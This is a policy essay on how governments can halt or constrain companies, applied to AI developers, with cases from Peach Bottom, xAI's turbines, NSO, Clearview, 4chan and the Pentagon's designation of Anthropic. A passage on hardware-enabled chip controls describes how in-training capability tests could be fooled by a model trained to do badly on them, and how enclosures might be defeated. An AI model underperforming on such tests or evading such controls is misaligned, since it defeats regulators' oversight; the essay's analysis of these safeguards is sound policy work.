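
### Regulators that stopped large companies

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had happened. The company had to convince the commission that it had fixed its management before it could restart the plant. The industry's own institute helped force out the company's two most senior executives. The first reactor restarted in 1989.

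The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million. The company later paid the plant's other owners about $131 million to settle their claims over the shutdown, more than 100 times the fine. For a firm that weighs costs and benefits, losing permission to operate was by far the larger penalty. The commission didn't have to estimate how large a fine would change the managers' minds, because the plant stayed shut until the managers satisfied the commission.

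A regulator can also limit a company without closing it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then barred Boeing from making more than 38 of the aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing could keep selling the aircraft, but it couldn't increase production beyond the cap until it satisfied the FAA. Quality problems and a strike kept production below 38 for much of that time, so the cap restricted Boeing less than it otherwise would have.

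Regulators seldom use these powers against large firms, because a shutdown would also hurt many people outside the firm. Philadelphia Electric could buy electricity elsewhere, but airlines that can't get planes from Boeing have only one other large supplier, with a waiting list of years. A company may also sue, ask politicians for help, or point out that the regulator approved what it now considers dangerous.

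Firms know that a regulator may not dare to revoke a licence. Suppose revocation would cost the hypothetical developer a year's revenue, or $50 billion, but the developer thinks there is only a 1% chance of it happening. The expected cost is $500 million, the same amount the developer gains by skipping the test. A cap that cost $5 billion and had a 50% chance of being used would have an expected cost of $2.5 billion, five times as much. For an AI developer, the cap might limit the size of its next training run without affecting its existing customers.

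### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A dispute over air pollution shows that a frontier developer can operate for years without the permits its opponents say it needs. In June 2024 xAI began running gas turbines to power Colossus 1, its data centre in South Memphis, Tennessee. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the company ran as many as 35 turbines without permits or controls on smog-forming pollution, and applied for permits only about six months after it started.

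Local officials said an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days. According to Fortune (2025), a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. The county health department also relied on an exemption for "nonroad engines", which normally covers things like construction equipment, according to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. In July 2025 the department permitted 15 turbines, although community groups had asked it to shut xAI down and fine it.

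xAI then did much the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the sequence. xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator about its plans on 25 July 2025. Four days later the regulator replied that the turbines needed no permit, because each was "mobile", fixed to a trailer, and "temporary", staying for less than 12 months. There were 18 turbines by the end of August, 27 by December and 33 by mid-April 2026.

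The NAACP says that xAI needed two permits before building anything: Mississippi's construction permit for new stationary sources of pollution, and a permit for major sources, which requires the best available pollution controls. xAI had neither for these turbines. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 could emit about 1,730 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice as much as the next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area.

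In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its long-held position that such turbines need permits. Thermal images taken nearly two weeks later showed 15 of them running, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Mississippi's regulator said the EPA had not changed its decision. The site continued to grow, reaching 57 turbines in June according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Regulators' emails showed 59 by July, according to Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026).

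The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April under the Clean Air Act, which private groups can enforce in court. The NAACP wants a judge to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI argues that mobile turbines are exempt and that it relied on the regulator's letter. It also says the NAACP has no right to sue, and that private enforcement is unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law.

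In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It said that Mississippi had decided no permit was necessary and that the data centre was "critical to the economy" and the military, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's model, "a matter of paramount national security".

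Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the suit but not end it. She reasoned that officials can block a private suit under the Act only by bringing and diligently pursuing their own, and the EPA had not brought one (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the government can end the case.

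In the latest ruling, on 30 October, Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She found that the position the regulator had given xAI did not bind the court, and that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted. She also rejected the argument that private suits are unconstitutional (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case can continue, but the decision did not settle whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*) or grant the immediate halt that the NAACP had requested in May.

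The disputed turbines may be gone before the court decides whether they were legal. xAI expects to complete a permanent power plant in early 2027, and in July it agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said that full removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*). In November the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

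If xAI loses, a single violation lasting a year would cost it at most about $45 million. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Even that is less than 0.1% of the value of its parent company, SpaceX, which was worth more than $2 trillion in June.

xAI did not defy the state regulator. It asked first and applied for permits for its permanent plant. The permit rules didn't stop the turbines because the officials who could have enforced them agreed with xAI that the turbines were exempt. Mississippi stood to gain a $20 billion investment, which gave it a reason to interpret the exemption generously. A government that depended on a developer's models or taxes could be similarly lenient in applying AI licensing rules. The NAACP could sue over the turbines without the regulator's help, but New York's and Illinois's AI laws don't allow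 private suits, so only officials can enforce them.

### Recalling or deleting a model

The EU doesn't license models before their release, but it can order a developer to take one off the market. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of turnover, so the order relies on deterrence unless online platforms and cloud companies stop offering the model. A recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and a market ban in Europe wouldn't stop a developer from using the model in its own laboratory in California.

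American regulators have gone further in a few cases and made companies destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of training facial-recognition software on customers' pictures without proper consent. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the pictures and the models it had built with them. The commission reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data.

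Unlike a fine, deletion takes away what the firm gained. An ideologically opposed developer might gladly pay $1.5 billion if it could keep its model. But it is hard to make sure that no copies survive, because even a large model's weights fit on a few hard drives, which a determined founder could hide. The companies in the commission's cases agreed to delete their models. Their violations concerned how they had obtained data, but a developer could train a very dangerous model on data it had every right to use.

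### The suit to halt frontier development

No licensing authority can yet halt development of the most advanced AI models, but some campaigners want a court to do so. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want to block further development of these models and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

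Under that law a judge can forbid a business practice, so plaintiffs who win could stop the work without proving the dollar value of the damage it would do. But private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight a practice, which may help the nonprofits here. They would then have to persuade a judge that building frontier models is unfair, even though legislators have passed laws to regulate the work on the assumption that it will continue.

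A suit to stop development puts the burden of proof on the people who bring it, while a licence would put it on the developers. A judge would also have to decide which models to ban and when a safer one could go ahead, with far less technical help than a specialist agency would have. An order would bind only the companies in the case, so a rival could carry on.

The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger. But if a court stopped companies because their leaders had spoken frankly about risk, other leaders would learn to say less, and a founder who welcomed the risk would have even more reason to keep quiet.

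### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Critics object that licences protect established companies from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason. A large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a new one. Officials may also come to see the industry's interests as their own. For years, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft.

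The cost of applying for a licence could burden a start-up far more than a large AI developer. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $56 million. A $20 million application would add more than a third to a start-up's bill for that run, but would equal 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion. As chips become cheaper, a threshold fixed at a number of operations would also cover smaller companies.

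Legislators can reduce this problem by raising the threshold as costs fall, paying for the tests with public money and giving existing developers no say over new applicants. The largest companies also don't always want licences. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, when his company was much larger, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind about what was good for the country, but he evidently didn't see licensing as an advantage for OpenAI.

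Weaker competition would matter less if it made developers safer, and a regulator can watch three companies more closely than 30. But each of the three would be harder to shut down, because more customers would depend on it. Banking regulators faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis and began requiring large banks to plan for their own closure. An AI licence could require a developer to show how hospitals, government agencies and other essential customers would move to another company's model if the developer lost its licence. A regulator would find it much easier to revoke the licence if it knew these customers could switch within a week.

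## Cutting off chips, cloud services, payments and government contracts

A developer that trains models without a licence and ignores the fines still needs chips, electricity and money. The companies that supply these usually have no dispute with the regulator, so a government can threaten them instead. If they stop serving the developer, it can no longer operate.

Penalties can deter suppliers in the ordinary way. Under American export law, the maximum civil penalty for a large illegal sale is twice the value of the sale. Suppose a chipmaker would make a $700 million profit by selling $1 billion of chips to a banned developer. It could owe $2 billion, so if it cared only about money, it would refuse if it thought the chance of paying that penalty was above 35%. A founder who valued the forbidden outcome at billions of dollars could offer triple the price, but the maximum penalty would triple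 too. At any price, the chipmaker would refuse if it thought the chance of paying the maximum was above 50%.

Cutting off a firm is most likely to work when few companies can supply what it needs, it can't quickly find a substitute, and the suppliers have a lot to lose by breaking the law. A smuggler's shell company may have almost nothing to lose, because it has too few assets to pay a fine or damages.

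### Spammers and their banks

In the early 2010s, people who advertised counterfeit drugs and software by spam email were hard to stop, but they needed banks to process their customers' credit cards. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2011 study by the same research group, which made 76 purchases and traced the payments. Just three banks handled the money for goods advertised in more than 95% of the spam. A seller could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks, and the old bank might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had held back to cover refunds.

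Companies whose products were being copied began to use this weakness. They bought a counterfeit, identified the bank that took the payment, and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. McCoy and colleagues tracked the results with 429 successful purchases from 40 sales programmes over about two years. When a programme stopped using a bank account, they checked where the programme's next payment went.

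| Next purchase after an account went out of use | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove both kinds of seller to new banks, but only the software sellers became more likely to stop taking payments. The numbers are small, and the accounts were not chosen at random. The sellers' messages to one another are stronger evidence. One seller wrote on a Russian-language forum that the sun was setting on counterfeit software, and a week later another post reported that every programme had closed. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, later said that 90% of the programmes had closed (Savage (2013)).

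McCoy and colleagues think that the software campaign succeeded because the complainant targeted every programme and every new account. A bank that accepted a software seller could expect trouble almost immediately, so even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to accept one. The drug campaign was less consistent, and the drug business was larger and more profitable.

The sellers who survived found ways around the complaints. Two programmes selling counterfeit software dropped the complaining company's products but kept selling counterfeits of other brands. Some drug sellers disguised their transactions as sales of groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug transactions with the wrong category code rose from about 10% when the study began in 2010 to close to 70% in its last two months. One software seller processed its payments through a Spanish car-rental agency. By 2016,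 rogue payment processors had built systems to detect and block investigators' test purchases, according to McCoy (2016).

Evasion also lost the sellers customers. After one drug programme began asking new customers for photo identification, a spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found a similar problem at vDOS, a website that sold attacks on other websites. When vDOS lost access to PayPal and turned to Bitcoin, customers who had used ordinary payments were unlikely to switch.

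All these sellers wanted money, so losing their income removed their reason to continue. WikiLeaks is more like an ideologically opposed developer, because it publishes leaked documents for political reasons. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling its donations in December 2010, and WikiLeaks said the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue. It cut back its work but survived, partly on Bitcoin donations, and was still publishing major leaks in 2016. A developer with a rich backer might also survive without customers' payments. But it would need billions of dollars to build a frontier model, while WikiLeaks could run on a small budget.

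### NSO Group on the Entity List

The US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on its Entity List in November 2021, although Israel's government had permitted the company to export. The department acted because foreign governments had used NSO's products against journalists, activists and officials. American companies need a licence to supply a listed firm, and Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) notes that the department applied a "presumption of denial" to applications to supply NSO. A listing can cut a firm off from software licences and cloud services as well as physical goods, according to SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026).

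NSO then lost money for years. Its lenders, who had lent it about $500 million, took control and handed the shares to one of its founders, Omri Lavie, in 2023. Under him the company returned to near break-even and made slight profits, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that an American group had bought control and invested "tens of millions of dollars" (SiliconANGLE's *US investor consortium buys controlling stake in spyware developer NSO Group* (2025)). Investors had valued NSO at about $1 billion in 2019.

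The listing probably caused only part of that fall. NSO had already borrowed the $500 million to buy out a previous owner, and it also faced a worldwide scandal and lawsuits from WhatsApp and Apple. The listing did not stop NSO from making spyware. Its government customers could keep buying from it, and it could still hire Israeli programmers.

NSO badly wanted to get off the blacklist. Its new owners made David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, its chairman, and executives hoped the sale would help get the company removed (Kabri, in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*). NSO also published a report promising to respect human rights. The report gave no concrete evidence that NSO was keeping its promises, and experts quoted in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* saw it as part of the company's campaign for removal. A calculating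 firm will do what it thinks will end a sanction, so the government has to ask for something it can check.

The Entity List restricts what Americans can sell to a company but doesn't stop them from investing in it. The number of American investors in spyware companies rose from 11 in 2023 to 31 in 2024, according to an Atlantic Council report described in The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* (2025). An AI developer under a similar restriction could keep raising money from American investors.

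### How replaceable an AI developer's suppliers are

| What the developer needs | Number of suppliers | How hard they are to replace | Exposure to American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | A few designers, led by Nvidia; TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading designs | Very hard; a new advanced factory takes years | High, because even TSMC depends on American technology |
| Rented computing power | A handful of giants and many smaller companies | Moderately hard at frontier scale | High for American companies, lower elsewhere |
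| Electricity | Often one local utility | Fairly easy to replace with gas turbines, if the developer can get them | High in the United States |
| Customers' payments | Few card networks, many banks | Easy for a developer with rich backers | High for large banks |

New chips come closest to meeting all three conditions for a successful cut-off. The United States has already used the dependence of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on chips made with American technology against it. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and the following year extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying the company. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, but by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and its revenue in 2024 was almost back to the 2020 level. Huawei had a large home market and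 a government determined to help it, both of which a private developer in California would lack if its own government cut it off.

The Entity List covers only foreign firms and people, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before officials could order chipmakers to stop supplying a Californian developer. A court might already be able to do something similar, because an injunction also binds people who knowingly help the defendant disobey it. If a judge had ordered a developer to stop training, the judge might punish a cloud company that kept renting it chips for training.

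### Checks by cloud companies and reports of large training runs

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

A cloud company could hardly overlook a frontier training run, since renting the chips costs tens of millions of dollars. Verifying the customer means finding out who ultimately owns it, to stop a banned developer from renting chips through a new company. The developer could still divide the work among several front companies and cloud providers, but the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, which is slower when they are spread out.

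The proposed rule covered only foreign customers, so it would have missed a developer in California. The largest cloud companies also have a financial interest in some of their customers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A cloud company may be slow to report a developer if the report would reduce the value of its stake in that developer.

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 modern chips, had to report its size and location. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A defiant developer could have refused to report, but hiding would have been harder if its chipmaker and cloud company had to report too.

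### Megaspeed and the limits of export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed to the Entity List. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was among Nvidia's biggest customers. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the listing also covers six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and carries a presumption that export licence applications will be denied.

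The Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting chips or would do so, but did not assert that any diversion had happened. A risk is much easier to establish than a violation, so adding a company to the Entity List is in principle faster than fining it. But officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the company could buy American chips until it was listed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*).

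Megaspeed was the first addition to the list in 13 months, according to Reuters. A panel of government departments had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but by June the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In December 2025, Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. A firm facing a cut-off may therefore expect to escape it through its government's help or a trade negotiation.

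### Chips that stop working without a renewal

An export control can't do anything about a chip after the sale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British government research agency ARIA, describes a design meant to solve this by building controls into the chips. The paper says the design could work where deterrence fails, including against groups that are indifferent to punishment.

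The manufacturer would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check it against a set of rules. The processors in a data centre would also exchange signed messages to calculate how much computing power a training run had used in total. Otherwise a developer could stay under a limit on each chip by spreading the run across more chips.

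One rule could require a valid licence for any training run above a certain size, and the processors would halt the run if the licence expired. Another could make the chips test a model during training and stop if it became too capable. The processors would also block the AI chips from operating unless the processors' firmware was updated regularly, perhaps every three months. A regulator could therefore stop a developer remotely by withholding updates or a new licence.

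If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger deletion of the secret keys that the processor uses to prove its identity. The chip could also destroy itself by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping this mechanism separate from the processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The renewal period limits how much computing a developer can do after breaking with the regulator. In 90 days, 11,600 chips can complete about 90% of a run of 10²⁶ operations, so a three-month licence would expire just before they finished. With twice as many chips, a developer that broke with the regulator just after renewing its licence could finish the run more than a month before the licence expired. The regulator could shorten the period or require a separate licence for each run.

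The complete system is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to have weaker security and simpler rules. As of April 2025, Nvidia's technology for encrypting work on its AI chips could not handle jobs that used several chips at once. The enclosures would also have to withstand attacks by governments. A hostile developer would have the chips in its own building and could ruin hundreds of them while learning to open one safely.

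Testing a model during training is even harder, because a developer could train it to do badly on the tests. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. A limit on total computing power doesn't depend on the model's answers, so it would be more reliable against a firm that wanted to cheat.

Someone also has to control the rules. That could be the chip's owner, one government or a group of countries that must agree on any change. An owner with control could lift the restrictions on itself. A government with sole control could shut down a critic or a foreign competitor by refusing to renew their licence, so other countries might not buy the chips. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that everyone can inspect it, but inspection doesn't stop the legitimate holder of the keys from misusing them.

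### What a developer would still have

A ban on new chips does not stop a developer from using the ones it owns. With 100,000 modern chips, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. If the chips all lasted five years, it could complete more than 150 such runs. It would probably fall behind rivals as they bought better chips, but its models could still be dangerous.

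Cutting off electricity is more useful than cutting off chip sales for stopping a developer that has already bought its chips, because the developer needs power constantly. Pollution officials in Gujarat punished factories by cutting off their power, and an AI regulator could ask a utility to do the same. A developer with its own gas turbines, like xAI, would be harder to stop, because officials might have to cut off its gas as well.

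Some developers, such as Google, design their own AI chips and run their own cloud services. Ordering Nvidia and Amazon to stop supplying Google would therefore have little effect. But Google still relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. A regulator would have to order those manufacturers to stop supplying it, which might also hurt Google's cloud customers and everyone who uses its search engine.

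Chips are easier to smuggle in small quantities. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China and other places. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, less than half of the 11,600 needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A developer would need several such networks or one much larger supplier, which would be easier for the authorities to detect.

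Better training methods could make these quantities obsolete. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 11,600 chips today would take about 360 in five years. A regulator couldn't realistically trace every group of 360 chips. Supply controls are therefore better at delaying a capability than at preventing it forever, though a few years might be enough to develop defences.

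A finished model is the hardest to control through suppliers, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. A developer that had already trained a dangerous model could probably run it on a few servers, and if it had published the weights, other people could run the model on their own.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government can also cut off a developer's sales. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted Claude's use by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court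 upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider the continued integration of Claude a national-security risk.

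The government mainly argued that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations (Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). This argument is serious because a commander shouldn't discover during an operation that the supplier objects to it, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how an army may fight. Any customer can also refuse a product because it dislikes the terms.

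The Pentagon could have ended its own contract with Anthropic and bought another model, but the designation also restricted what Pentagon contractors could use. In its 13 October request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said that he had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

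The Pentagon acted immediately under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on urgent national-security grounds. Morse thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The contract itself was small for a company worth more than $1 trillion. Losing contractors' business could cost Anthropic more, since a defence company may prefer to use one AI model for all its work instead of keeping a separate one for the Pentagon. Anthropic still sued instead of dropping its two limits. Suing doesn't make it a defiant firm, because it asked the courts to decide, but the choice suggests that exclusion from government business may not change the mind of a developer with strong convictions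 and plenty of other customers.

The government used this power against a developer that wanted more limits on its AI than the government did. If officials could also cut off a developer's chips on the grounds that it was a security risk, they could do so to a cautious developer as easily as a reckless one, and the damage would be far greater than a lost contract. Congress could require officials to prove a specific safety violation to a judge before any cut-off. An emergency hearing can take place within days, soon enough to interrupt most large training runs, and would let the developer respond.

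## Firms that a regulator cannot reach

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because Anthropic is an American company with American customers. To punish a foreign developer, a regulator needs jurisdiction, which is legal authority over what the developer did. It also needs assets it can seize or staff it can arrest. If the developer keeps those in its home country, the regulator needs that country's help, for instance from its courts in collecting a fine.

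A court can cancel a regulator's penalty if the regulator lacks jurisdiction. Even a valid fine goes unpaid if the regulator can't reach any of the firm's assets or staff, and it may never be paid if the firm's home state is unwilling to help. A hostile home state may also retaliate, even when the regulator acts only within the regulator's own territory.

A hypothetical developer that gains $500 million by skipping a safety test might face a $1.5 billion fine from a foreign regulator. Even if the regulator is certain to catch the developer and win in court, the developer will skip the test if it thinks the regulator's chance of collecting the fine is below one in three.

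### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet so that police forces and other customers can identify people by their faces. European regulators have repeatedly found that this breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Britain kept a version of after leaving the EU.

| Country | Penalty | Date | What followed |
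|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 | Clearview did not challenge it |
| UK | £7.5 million | May 2022 | Clearview appealed |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 | The regulator failed to deliver its decision |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | October 2022 and April 2023 | Clearview had paid neither by May 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if it continued | May 2024 | Clearview did not object, so it could not appeal |

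noyb, an Austrian privacy group, puts the EU fines at roughly €100 million and says that Clearview simply ignores them. Clearview had still not paid, noyb said in October 2025, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The GDPR requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, whom regulators can contact, but Clearview never did. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, notes that this makes it harder even to deliver documents to the company.

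Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, said the company had no clients or premises in France and that EU privacy law didn't apply to it, according to Fortune (2024). The company made a similar argument in court only in Britain. The GDPR as applied in Britain covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people there. Clearview argued that it gathered pictures passively, without watching anyone, and that its work for foreign police and security agencies put it outside the law's scope.

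Clearview won at first, but the Upper Tribunal ruled for the regulator in October 2025. Privacy International, which took part in the case on the regulator's side, explains in *Clearview and the long arm of the law* that the tribunal ruled that gathering data so that someone can search it later counts as monitoring. The tribunal sent the dispute over the fine back to a lower tribunal, and in December it let Clearview appeal on jurisdiction, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). After more than three years, the regulator had established only that it was allowed to impose the fine, and that ruling was still open to appeal.

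An AI regulator might find jurisdiction harder to establish than in the Clearview case. Clearview had already collected images of British residents' faces, but a developer training a dangerous model in California may not affect anyone in Britain until the model causes harm.

When the Dutch regulator announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, it also said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's managers personally liable. Clearview called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some breaches of the GDPR are crimes. If prosecutors take up the case and win, executives could go to jail, though those who never visit Europe can ignore the threat unless the United States agrees to extradite them. Neither effort has led to a known penalty against anyone.

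Clearview has behaved differently where courts could reach it. It settled two lawsuits in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. The first settlement, in 2022, barred it from selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The second, which a judge approved in 2025, gave the people in the photos a claim to 23% of the company's value. This looks more like calculation than defiance, because Clearview conceded where refusing would have been expensive.

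### 4chan's refusal to pay Ofcom

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to foreign websites with British users. Under the Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, asked the American message board 4chan in 2025 for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of the risks from illegal content, but 4chan refused.

*4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom added £520,000: £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over the site's terms of service. *And finally… spin your wheels* (Scottish Legal News) reports that when Ofcom asked again for the March fines, 4chan's lawyer sent it another AI-generated picture of a hamster.

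4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their right to free speech. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He didn't decide whether the demands were constitutional or whether Ofcom could collect the fines.

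The shield may be enough for 4chan, which has no assets in Britain, so Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court for the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by a lawyer for 4chan, quotes two obstacles from the ruling. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they don't necessarily have to enforce penal judgments, which punish someone on behalf of a state. The second obstacle matters more for AI, because a fine for skipping a safety test might not restrict anyone's speech but would still be a punishment.

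Ofcom has had similar trouble with other websites. According to a letter from its head of online safety to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*), Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million, but only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000, or less than 2% of the amount due. If a foreign developer thought its own chance of paying was two in 11, a $1.5 billion fine would have an expected cost of about $270 million, too little to stop it from skipping the test.

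That is probably too pessimistic for large developers. Ofcom began with small, risky services, most of them overseas, and some had deliberately set up in places that disclose little about company ownership. Griffiths expects bigger firms to pay more often and to have British assets that Ofcom could seize. Some fined services have also changed their practices. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 and announced that the company had introduced age checks. Byrne himself says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused.

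Ofcom can also ask a British court to cut off a site's income or block the site in Britain. Ofcom can't do this merely because a company hasn't paid a fine, but Griffiths suggested that Parliament could remove that limit. Byrne says 4chan has accepted that Ofcom may block it, and British users could evade a block with a virtual private network.

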